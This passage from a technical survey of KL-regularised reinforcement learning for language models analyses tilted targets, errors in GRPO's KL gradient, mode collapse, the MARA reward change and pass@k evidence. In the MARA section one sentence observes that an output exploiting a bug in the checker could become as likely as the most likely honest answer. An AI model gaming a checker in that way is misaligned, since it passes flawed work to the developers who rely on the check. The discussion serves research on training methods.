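| Output | Reward | π(y)/a(y) | Pseudo-reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.685 | −0.045 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.802 | +0.073 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.685 | −0.045 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.732 | +0.003 |

Outputs 1, 2 and 3 have the same reward, but the probability of output 2 has grown by a smaller factor since the start, so the update favours it. At the tilted target, every output has a pseudo-reward of exactly β·log Z, here 0.732, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change, even with a small sample.

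### Outputs the policy never samples

The gradient estimate uses only the sampled outputs. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* how this affects rare correct answers. An answer with probability π(y) appears at least once among K samples with probability 1 − (1 − π(y))^K, which is about K·π(y) when K·π(y) is small. With 16 samples per prompt, an answer with probability 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 625 attempts at the prompt. In the other attempts, it contributes nothing to the estimate, and it loses probability whenever the update raises the probability of other answers.

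Lochab and colleagues, who study training without a penalty, call this loss irreversible. With a positive β, that is a little too strong, because an output's pseudo-reward rises without limit as its probability falls. But this bonus grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the probability has fallen, while the chance of sampling the output shrinks in direct proportion. If β is 0.01 and an output's probability has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, its bonus is only about 0.07, and the policy has to produce a million outputs, on average, to sample that one once. In real networks, an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, which can bring lost answers back, but there is no guarantee that it helps the right ones.

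### Training without a penalty

At β = 0 the pseudo-reward equals the reward, so every distribution over correct answers is optimal. The training path then determines which one the policy reaches.

Lochab and colleagues analyse a simple policy with one adjustable score, or logit, per output. All correct outputs have the same advantage, but the likelier ones are sampled more often, so their logits rise faster. At the start of the five-output example, each valid output has an advantage of 0.5. An average step of size 1 raises the logit of output 2 by 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11 and that of output 1 by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The odds of output 2 over output 1 rise from 2.2 to about 2.34, so the next step starts from more unequal probabilities. In a test with 20 outputs, three of them correct, the policy concentrated on the correct output that was likeliest at the start. When all outputs started equally likely,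 chance differences in the samples determined which correct output the policy concentrated on.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to prove the opposite, that policy gradient with a yes-or-no reward and no penalty converges to the fully correct policy with the least KL from its starting point. The proof describes training as repeatedly discarding the policy's failures and then fitting the policy exactly to what is left. If the policy class contains the filtered model, one round reaches it, and the odds between outputs 1 and 2 stay at 2.2. The two results can both be right because small steps on the logits do not perform that exact fit. The theorem also requires a kind of policy class that neural networks do not generally form, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

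Their experiments, which used no penalty, support the weaker claim that policies trained by reinforcement learning stay closer to the original model than policies trained on answers from another source, at the same accuracy on the new task. In a small image-labelling task, however, training on labels drawn from the correct distribution closest to the original model preserved older skills better than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached that distribution. A policy can stay fairly near the original model without keeping the original model's relative probabilities for correct answers.

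### What PPO and GRPO add

The basic update needs fresh samples after every step, which takes a lot of compute. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead takes several steps on samples from a slightly older policy and weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio near 1, which removes the incentive to change an output's probability much further in the same round. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It uses the group's average reward as the baseline and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

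Dividing by the standard deviation changes the target. At 90% validity the standard deviation is 0.3, so the division multiplies the reward signal by 3.3. GRPO computes its KL penalty separately, so the penalty does not grow with the reward. The effect is the same as dividing β by 3.3, or by 10 at 99% validity. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that normalised advantages and clipping can lead practical updates away from the ideal target.

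Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty. Dymetman cites the 2025 papers that introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which skips groups whose answers all pass or all fail. The argument is that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Clipping does not replace the penalty, because clipping restrains movement away from the previous policy, and many small movements can add up to a large distance from the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, fell clearly even with the usual reverse-KL penalty, as it did with DAPO and penalty-free GRPO.

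Training with a KL penalty can miss the target because the code estimates the KL gradient wrongly, because the policy class does not contain the target, or because the optimiser stops short or follows a bad path.

### Errors in the KL gradient

A program cannot sum the KL divergence over all possible texts, so it estimates it from samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a correct estimate of the divergence can give a wrong gradient when differentiated, and that several widely used programs contain this mistake.

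The simplest estimate is log(π(y)/a(y)) for a sampled y. It gives the right gradient when placed inside the pseudo-reward, as derived above. Some programs instead treat the estimate as a loss and differentiate it directly, which gives ∇log π(y), a gradient that averages to zero. This in effect sets β to zero and adds noise, whatever value of β appears in the settings.

GRPO differentiates a less noisy estimate, log(π(y)/a(y)) + a(y)/π(y) − 1. The extra terms average to zero, so the estimate of the KL is still correct on average. Its gradient, though, is that of KL(a‖π), the penalty with its arguments swapped. For a policy that makes a single choice, the optimum is then

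π(y) = β·a(y)/(c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their proportions, but the validity changes. In the five-output example at β = 0.455, it is 82% where the tilted target has 90%. At β = 0.05, 2.4% of outputs fail, compared with two in a billion under the tilted target.

Programs usually compute the loss for a text token by token. Even if the gradient for each token is right, the sum ignores how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. Tang and Munos show that the token-by-token version of GRPO's loss does not follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole texts. Half the square of log(π(y)/a(y)) is a biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient is correct on average. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that this holds only for samples from the current policy, since samples from an older policy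 bias this gradient too.

How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001, GRPO's loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They suspect that the policy stayed in a region where the two directions of KL nearly agree. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, and these two began far apart. There, GRPO's loss barely reduced the KL, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

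Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four combinations on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with β between 0.05 and 1:

| Estimate of the KL | Inside the pseudo-reward | Differentiated as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/a) | Correct gradient; stable training | Zero on average; often unstable |
| log(π/a) + a/π − 1 | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient (GRPO's version); stable training |

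The correct combination also gave better final models than GRPO's version. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The error therefore lowered accuracy in practice, but Shah and colleagues' accuracy results do not show how far each policy ended from its target.

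### When the policy class lacks the target

Even with a correct gradient, the policy can only reach distributions that its network can represent. Dymetman considers it normal for the target to fall outside this set, which is called misspecification. To reproduce the filtered model, a network that writes one token at a time must compute at every token how likely each continuation is to eventually pass the check. Earlier work proved that for some reference models and simple checks, no standard network of this kind can do this. Memorising a single valid text is easier, since the network only has to make one token nearly certain at each position.

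Dymetman argues that a small β then favours memorisation. For two policies π and π′ with validities μ and μ′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β·[KL(π′‖a) − KL(π‖a)].

As β shrinks, the difference in validity outweighs any difference in distance from the reference model. Dymetman compares two policies in the five-output example. The first has 93% validity and nearly the filtered model's proportions, with a total variation distance of 0.07 from that model. The second, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), has 98% validity but a distance of 0.54. Once β falls below about 0.064, J is higher for the second policy. This wouldn't matter if the class contained the tilted target, which has a higher J than either policy. If the class lacks the target, and its most valid members are also its most concentrated ones, lowering β leads toward mode collapse. Dymetman calls this conclusion a qualitative prediction and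 not a formal guarantee because, although the formula is exact, the claim that the most valid members are the most concentrated rests on general observations about language models.

### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tests the prediction on a model small enough for exact computation. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The reference model chooses each token based on all earlier ones, using randomly generated, mildly uneven probabilities, and it produces a valid sequence with probability about 0.35. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. Its third token cannot depend directly on the first, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. The program computes J and its gradient by going through all 27 sequences, so sampling noise and faulty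 KL estimates cannot explain the results.

| β | Entropy of the trained policy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy, measured here in nats, describes how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The policy's entropy starts at about 3.1 near the reference model, and the filtered model's is about 2.0. As β falls, the policy's validity approaches 1, but its entropy drops to 0.04 and a single sequence, 000, gets more than 99% of the probability. The policy's total variation distance from the filtered model first falls, as probability leaves the invalid sequences, then rises and settles near 0.67. Since almost all of the policy's probability is on 000 by then, this distance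 implies that the filtered model gives 000 a probability of about 0.33. The collapsed policy makes 000 nearly nine times as likely as the reference model does, while the filtered model makes no sequence even three times as likely.

Other bigram policies come much closer to the filtered model, and a separate search found one at a total variation distance of about 0.37. Dymetman also computed the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL, KL(p*‖π), which is about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But its validity is only about 0.39, barely above the reference model's 0.35. It would be of little use to a developer who wants correct outputs, so the experiment does not show that forward KL gives a better policy overall. Among bigram policies, high validity conflicts with matching the filtered model's proportions, and a small β gives priority entirely to validity.

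The pattern held for eight randomly generated reference models, whose validities ranged from 0.25 to 0.42. At β = 0.02, the trained policies had an average validity of 0.996 and total variation distance of 0.70. Their average entropy was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the severity of the collapse varied widely.

### Bad paths to a reachable target

Dymetman then let the policy's third token depend on both earlier tokens, which brought the target into the policy class. Training from the reference model still collapsed when β was small, because the steep early gradient toward higher validity concentrates the policy on a few valid sequences before it can get near the target. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. The larger class can represent every distribution that gives all 27 sequences some probability, and J has only one peak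 over those distributions. The collapsed policy therefore lies on a plateau rather than at a second optimum, and the lost sequences are so rare there that the gradient toward restoring them is tiny.

A similar failure accounts for part of the collapse in the bigram class, which Dymetman presents as an illustration of misspecification. A fully valid bigram policy can use at most three sequences, because each middle token must always be followed by the same last token, and the first token must match that last token. Misspecification explains why a policy near full validity abandons at least six of the nine valid sequences, but not why it ends up with one. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 together hold about 51% of the filtered model's probability, and a bigram policy can approximate a mixture of them in the reference model's proportions arbitrarily closely. That mixture has a KL of about 1.7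 nats from the reference model, compared with 2.2 for 000 alone, so at equal validity its J is higher by about 0.4β. The policy trained at β = 0.2 is close to this mixture, but those trained at smaller β ended on 000 even though a better policy was available. At β = 0.01 the difference in J is only about 0.004, which leaves little gradient to correct the mistake.

Large models give less direct evidence, because nobody can compute their best reachable policy. Jia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three combinations of reward size and β. The ratio of the reward gap between right and wrong answers to β was 5,000, 2,000 or 200. Even the smallest ratio multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^200, so all three tilted targets are practically identical to the filtered model. Yet accuracy leveled off earlier in the runs with larger ratios, and the run with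 the smallest ratio ended with lower accuracy. Differences between the ideal targets cannot explain these results, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, since larger rewards also change the size of the updates.

In another experiment, they rewarded higher entropy for the first 500 steps and then trained normally for 500 more. Entropy rose during the first half, but final accuracy was no better than without the bonus. So a temporary change of path does not always help the way the warm start did in Dymetman's small model. However, the two experiments measured different things. A run could level off at the same accuracy whether or not the policy preserved the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

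## Is the loss of diversity the fault of the divergence or of the target?

Models fine-tuned with rewards often give less varied answers than their reference models, and two ICLR 2026 papers give different explanations. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the target is diverse but training loses that diversity because it minimises reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings define a target that is already concentrated, so even perfect training would produce collapse. If training is at fault, developers need a different divergence or a better optimiser. If the target is at fault, they have to change the reward, because a better optimiser would only make the collapse more complete.

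### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking because it tends to settle on a few peaks of the target, and forward KL mass-covering because it spreads over all of them. Kruszewski and colleagues apply this distinction to reward training, and add that the reward term in the gradient has a weight of 1/β. As β shrinks, they argue, training comes to resemble plain reward maximisation even though the target stays diverse.

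The objective penalizes a loss of diversity only weakly. Suppose a policy produces only a set of outputs that holds 1% of the target's probability, and keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the target. Its reverse KL to the target is log 100, or 4.6 nats, which lowers J by 4.6β. At β = 0.001 that is 0.0046, about as much as the policy would lose by failing the check on one more output in 200. The forward KL from the target to the same policy is infinite.

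GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how policies behave when they cannot match the target. When they fit a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, reverse KL picks one peak and forward KL stretches over both. But if every output has its own adjustable probability, both divergences recover both peaks, because each divergence is zero only when the policy equals the target. They count large language models among these flexible policies, though nobody has established how close large models come to that case. Dymetman's bigram experiment shows what happens when a policy is not flexible enough. The reply also covers only the optimum, which training may not reach. Dymetman's larger policy class contained the target, and training still collapsed when β was small.

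### What the log-odds show

The case against the target rests on the formula for preserved odds, which GX-Chen and colleagues write in logarithms:

log[p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂)] = log[a(y₁)/a(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the target makes the higher-reward output e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as the other. When the rewards come from a learned model, a gap of 0.1 may be noise, but the target still gives the lower-reward output almost no probability. A policy fitted to the target by forward KL would do the same.

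When the reference probabilities differ too, β determines which output is more likely under the target. In one of the paper's simulations, an output with reward 0.75 has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and an output with reward 1 has −5.95. The two are equally likely under the target at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The lower-reward output is more likely above that value, and the higher-reward output is more likely below it. In the simulated policies, the more likely output changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts.

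When two outputs have equal rewards, the target keeps their odds under the reference model at every β, so lowering β never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a defect because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward output has high probability. Kruszewski and colleagues treat the same property as preserving diversity. The two papers therefore agree on the target for yes-or-no rewards but judge it by different standards.

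The final abstract lists equal verifiable rewards among the settings that tend to produce a target concentrated on one high-reward region. The formula supports this only where the reference model already strongly prefers one region. In that case, the concentration comes from pretraining rather than fine-tuning. With graded rewards and a small β, the target itself creates the concentration. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for tidy formatting can turn the first case into the second, because correct answers no longer have equal rewards. At β = 0.001, the untidy correct answers practically disappear from the target.

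### Forward-KL penalties toward the reference model

Some developers try to preserve diversity by replacing the penalty KL(π‖a) with KL(a‖π). This gives the different target described earlier, in which an output's probability is proportional to a(y)/(c − r(y)) for some constant c. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it does not give forward-KL fitting of any fixed target. The gradient of the new objective is

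Σ [π(y)·r(y) + β·a(y)]·∇log π(y),

while fitting a fixed target h by forward KL follows Σ h(y)·∇log π(y). The weights in the first sum contain the policy itself, so no fixed h can reproduce them unless all rewards are equal.

The new target can also be concentrated. If two outputs start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, it makes the better one about 200 times as likely as the other. That ratio is far smaller than the 10^43 under the exponential tilt, but a user would still rarely see the other output.

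A forward-KL penalty may preserve diversity for another reason. *The Choice of Divergence*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses the penalty as rehearsal, in which the policy keeps training on outputs from the reference model, and this stops it from forgetting them. KL(a‖π) grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of those outputs approaches zero, so the penalty directly discourages the loss of rare answers, regardless of the target it implies.

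A loss of diversity in a GRPO run with the standard KL penalty can't be clearly attributed to reverse KL, because GRPO's usual KL estimate has the gradient of a forward KL toward the reference model at each token. Tang and Munos found this, and Zhang and Ba (2026) confirm it in *EMA Policy Gradient*. Zhang and Ba also replaced the fixed reference model with a slowly moving average of the policy's own parameters. On mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method scored higher than GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k, although a moving reference lets the policy drift farther from the original model.

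### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to fix the target by changing the reward, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ above which an output counts as good, and picks as the anchor, z, the good output that the reference model finds likeliest. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every good output y gets

r(z) + β·[log a(z) − log a(y)].

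The bonus is largest for good outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability, and it exactly offsets that low probability. Putting the new reward into the tilt gives a(y)·exp(new reward/β) = a(z)·exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good output y.

In the five-output example at β = 0.455, the anchor is output 2. Output 1's reward rises from 1 to 1.36 and output 3's to 1.09. The new target gives each of the three valid outputs a probability of 0.31 and has 92% validity.

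MARA achieves this by giving up the reference odds, which also removes the cap on the density ratio. Output 1 becomes about 3.1 times as likely as under the reference model, above the ordinary target's limit of 2. In general, this factor is inversely proportional to an output's reference probability, so it has no upper limit. A text that exploits a bug in the checker becomes as likely as the reference model's most likely honest answer, even if the reference model would produce that text only once in a trillion attempts.

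An exactly uniform target for language would also put most of its probability on long, odd texts, because many more long texts than short ones pass a typical check. Without a length limit, the target would not exist. The problem is milder in training because the program picks the anchor from each batch of samples and can only raise the rewards of outputs that the policy produces.

### GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments

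The simplest experiment prompts Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets 0. Most runs reached a reward close to 1. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. In most of them that answer was 1, which was already more likely under the reference model. With MARA, many runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often.

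GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but it supports both diagnoses. MARA changed the outcome by adding only a small constant to the reward for the rarer answer, so the shape of the target matters. However, because the rewards were equal, the ordinary target has the reference model's odds at every β, and a complete collapse onto 1 matches it only if those odds were already extreme. And if most collapsed runs ended on 1, some ended on 2, which no tilted target for this task could favour, so those runs must have gone wrong in training.

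For open-ended questions, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on real user prompts with a learned reward model and tested on other prompts with a second reward model. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other samples as the baseline for each sample.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Phrase diversity | Diversity of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
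| Reference model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with the forward-KL penalty did best on the test reward and on two of the three diversity measures. The standard error on the number of distinct kinds of answer is about 0.25, so its lead over RLOO on that measure is roughly two standard errors, while the reverse-KL version's lead is small enough to be chance. Diversity of meaning fell by a similar amount under every method. Ordinary training hardly reduced the other two measures, so the experiment was not a demanding test of whether a method can prevent collapse.

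The last experiment trained models that write chemical formulas to propose drug molecules that bind well and are easy to make. Adding MARA to REINVENT, a strong existing method, increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12% on average, depending on the task and the threshold. On one task, the mean number at the stricter threshold rose from 1,614 to 1,796, but the standard deviations across five seeds were 407 and 210. MARA did not consistently improve broader measures of structural variety.

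### A test using pass@k

With a yes-or-no reward, the target's pass@k is at least the reference model's on every prompt, for every k and every β. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β), which is greater than 1, so it never lowers validity. Pass@k on a prompt is 1 − (1 − validity)^k, which rises with validity. If a trained policy has a lower pass@k than the reference model on its own training prompts, it does not match the target, so the target cannot account for that loss of diversity.

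Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, makes this argument and concludes that the loss comes from training on finite samples. This conclusion is too strong, because the argument only rules out the target as the cause. The loss could have other causes, such as a policy class that does not contain the target. For example, a network with shared parameters might maximise its average reward by doing worse on a few hard prompts.

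The test works in only one direction, since a policy that always gives the same correct answer has a perfect pass@k but no diversity. On new prompts, a loss may also come from poor generalisation, because the target for a prompt constrains the policy only if training reaches that prompt.

Whether the inequality holds also depends on the sampling settings. Evaluators often lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or drop the least likely tokens. Lowering the temperature over whole outputs would preserve the inequality, because the result is still a tilt of the equally sharpened reference model. But programs lower it token by token, and then the inequality can fail.

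### Applying the test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their reference models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models won when each model had one attempt at a problem, and the reference models won when each had tens or hundreds. Most of these comparisons used test problems, but the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and measured success on those same problems:

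| Policy | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell by 2.9 points on the training problems, a net loss of about 58 problems, so the final policy fails the test. It fell further on the test problems, by 5.2 points, and poor generalisation may explain the difference.

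The shortfall is bigger in pass@1. The filtered model solves every problem the reference model can ever solve, so its pass@1 would be at least 67%, while the trained policy reached 42.5%. The trained policy lost some of what the reference model could do and did not gain most of what the target offers.

These results are evidence against the target being the cause, but they don't show that reverse KL is the cause either. Yue and colleagues removed the KL penalty from these runs, and with β = 0 there is no tilted target from which to measure a reverse KL. Adding a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The loss also did not occur with every algorithm. One of the six they compared ended with pass@256 on the training problems half a point above the reference model's.

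Yue and colleagues find that training adds no fundamentally new solutions and loses some old ones. A target that only reweights the reference model's outputs would explain the first finding but not the second. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the reference model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the reference model's did not close the gap in pass@k.

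Later work mostly supports the reweighting account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems for which a small model's most likely answer was correct only after training. The reference model solved all 29 within 64 samples. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that the trained model solved some problems on which the reference model had failed 256 times, though losses elsewhere increasingly offset these gains. Such gains are compatible with the tilt, since a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

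### Are the losses real?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k overstates the reference model's ability, because that model often reaches a right answer by flawed reasoning. It proposes counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand 25 very hard school problems that the reference model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. If training does make sound reasoning more common among correct answers, it departs from the target in a way most developers would welcome, since the target keeps soundly reasoned and poorly reasoned correct answers in their original proportions.

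Yang (2026) raises a statistical objection in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, after testing whether nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, beat their reference models when given few attempts but fell behind when given many. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model showed this pattern, and only narrowly. None did after correction for multiple tests. Length limits distort the comparison because reference models write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one reference model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for the model trained from it.

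On 1,060 new problems with a 32,000-token limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their reference model at between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two with 7 billion did not. In four GRPO runs from another 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yang found a deficit that began at around 200 attempts and lasted up to 4,096. The losses are real, but they seem less general than the early plots suggested.

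Yang's data allow a more precise check than pass@k. Under the tilted target, a prompt's final validity depends only on β and its starting validity, so two prompts with the same starting validity must end with the same final validity. The reference model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts on each of two AIME problems. After training, the policy succeeded in 105 of 128 attempts on one and in none on the other. Yang found such divergence in every pair of models and showed that no reasonably smooth curve from starting to final success could fit the data. On average, hard prompts improved. The late deficit came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable prompts on which the policy had settled on one repeated wrong answer. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the policy still failed on most of these prompts. The problems were new to the policy, so uneven generalisation may explain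 part of the pattern.

GRPO can lose the ability to solve problems that the reference model rarely solves, which Zhou attributes to groups of samples that contain no success. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal, but updates on other prompts still change the shared parameters and can erase the rare solution. Zhou therefore applies GRPO only to prompts that the reference model solves at least once in eight samples, and keeps the policy close to the reference model on the rest. Across three training seeds, this improved both pass@1 and coverage at many attempts over ordinary GRPO. This fits the proposed mechanism, although in the formal model Zhou assumes that the policy abandons rare solutions and does not derive this from GRPO.

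### Strategy collapse

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, October 2026) considers diversity in ways of solving a problem rather than in single outputs. It defines a strategy as a group of outputs that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. On competition mathematics, these groups largely matched methods that a person would recognise as different.

They prove that, under assumptions about learning rate and output length, training with GRPO or either of two variants concentrates nearly all probability on one strategy per problem while accuracy stays strictly between zero and one. Another theorem, similar to GX-Chen and colleagues' result, is about the optimum rather than the path of training. It shows that with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty (a symmetrised relative of KL), the best distribution over strategies concentrates on one of them if the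 gap between the two highest rewards is large compared with β.

That second theorem does not show that the tilted target over whole outputs is concentrated. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. The filtered model keeps only the successes, so it uses the methods at odds of 9 to 8. Now suppose the policy can change how often it uses each method but not how often each method fails. Each method's average success rate then acts as a graded reward. The two rewards differ by 0.1, so at β = 0.001 the best available policy uses the better method e^100 times as often as the other. The same yes-or-no reward gives a diverse target and a collapsed optimum, and they differ only because of what the policy can represent. Real networks probably fall somewhere between these cases.

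In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose for a time and then dropped abruptly in two model families and under five training recipes, including GRPO with KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. They attribute the drop to the policy concentrating on fewer strategies than accurate reasoning needs. But a policy could in principle concentrate on a correct strategy for each problem, so concentration alone need not lower accuracy.

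Huang and colleagues' remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the policy with several solution methods for each training problem and penalises unequal progress among them. It beat the other methods by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models, and it avoided the late drop. Mesh Learning changes both the samples and the objective, so we can't tell from these results which change contributed more to the gains.

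## How do distribution-matching methods fit the target, and what do they cost?

The reverse-KL policy gradient does little to raise the probability of a good output that the policy has almost stopped producing. With distribution matching, the developer can fit the policy to the tilted target or the filtered model using a different divergence. The policy can still learn from its own samples, but each sample gets a different weight. The weights are often noisy, and most depend on Z, which the program has to estimate.

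### A target that gives scores but no samples

Let P(y) be the target's unnormalised score for output y. For the tilted target, P(y) = a(y)·exp(r(y)/β). For the filtered model, P(y) is a(y) if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. Researchers call a distribution defined by such scores an energy-based model, because physicists write the scores as exp(−energy). We can compute P(y) for any given output from the reference model and the reward, and the ratio of two outputs' scores gives their exact relative odds under the target.

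Sampling from the target is much harder. A developer can sample from the filtered model by discarding the reference model's failures, but this takes 1/A1 attempts per sample on average. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) sets up targets in which every text must contain a given word. One of the words, "Wikileaks", has a frequency of about 8 in a million, so a single sample would take about 125,000 attempts. Markov chain methods, which change a text step by step until it follows the target distribution, can be extremely slow, and it is hard to tell when they have converged. Distribution matching does the heavy computation during training and produces a policy that anyone can sample directly.

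### The distributional policy gradient

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, worked out how to fit such a target without sampling from it. Their energy-based models combined an ordinary sequence model with features of the whole sequence, such as whether a string of 30 binary digits contained a certain pattern. Maximising P(y) as a reward would concentrate the policy on a few sequences, so they minimised the forward KL instead. Only one part of KL(p‖π) depends on the policy, −Σ p(y)·log π(y), and therefore

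−∇KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y)·∇log π(y) = E_π[ (p(y)/π(y))·∇log π(y) ].

The last step multiplies and divides by π(y), which turns a sum weighted by the target into an average over samples from the policy. This is importance sampling, and the result is the distributional policy gradient (DPG). It has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with the ratio w = p(y)/π(y) as the pseudo-reward.

Near the target, the DPG update is almost the same as the reverse-KL update. For the slightly distorted policy from the five-output example, (0.20, 0.34, 0.36, 0.05, 0.05), and the tilted target at β = 0.455, the DPG pseudo-reward after subtracting the average is +0.165 for output 2 and −0.10 for outputs 1 and 3. The reverse-KL values, divided by β to put them on the same scale, are +0.160 and −0.098.

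DPG and reverse KL updates differ greatly for outputs that the policy rarely samples. Suppose the target gives an output probability p = 0.1 and the policy gives it probability π. DPG weights the output by p/π when it is sampled, so its average weight per sample is π·(p/π) = 0.1, however small π becomes. Under reverse KL, the corresponding product is π·log(p/π), which is 0.0046 when π is 1 in 1,000 and about 0.00001 when π is 1 in a million. But the DPG weight is constant only on average. With 16 samples per prompt, an output with probability 1 in a million appears about once in 62,500 visits to the prompt, and then it has a weight of 100,000.

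Korbak and colleagues point out that DPG does not maximise its pseudo-reward, P(y)/π(y), even though the formula looks like reward maximisation. The average pseudo-reward over the policy's samples is ΣP(y) = Z for every policy that gives all outputs some probability, so changing from one such policy to another cannot increase it.

### Requirements on the whole distribution

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied DPG to GPT-2 and used it for requirements on the whole set of outputs. Its example is a model that always writes about sports and mentions a female character in half of its texts.

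They describe each text by features φ₁(y), φ₂(y) and so on, and state the average that each feature should have. Among all distributions with those averages, they choose the one with the least KL from the reference model. When the requirements concern only averages, the solution usually has the form

P(y) = a(y)·exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …).

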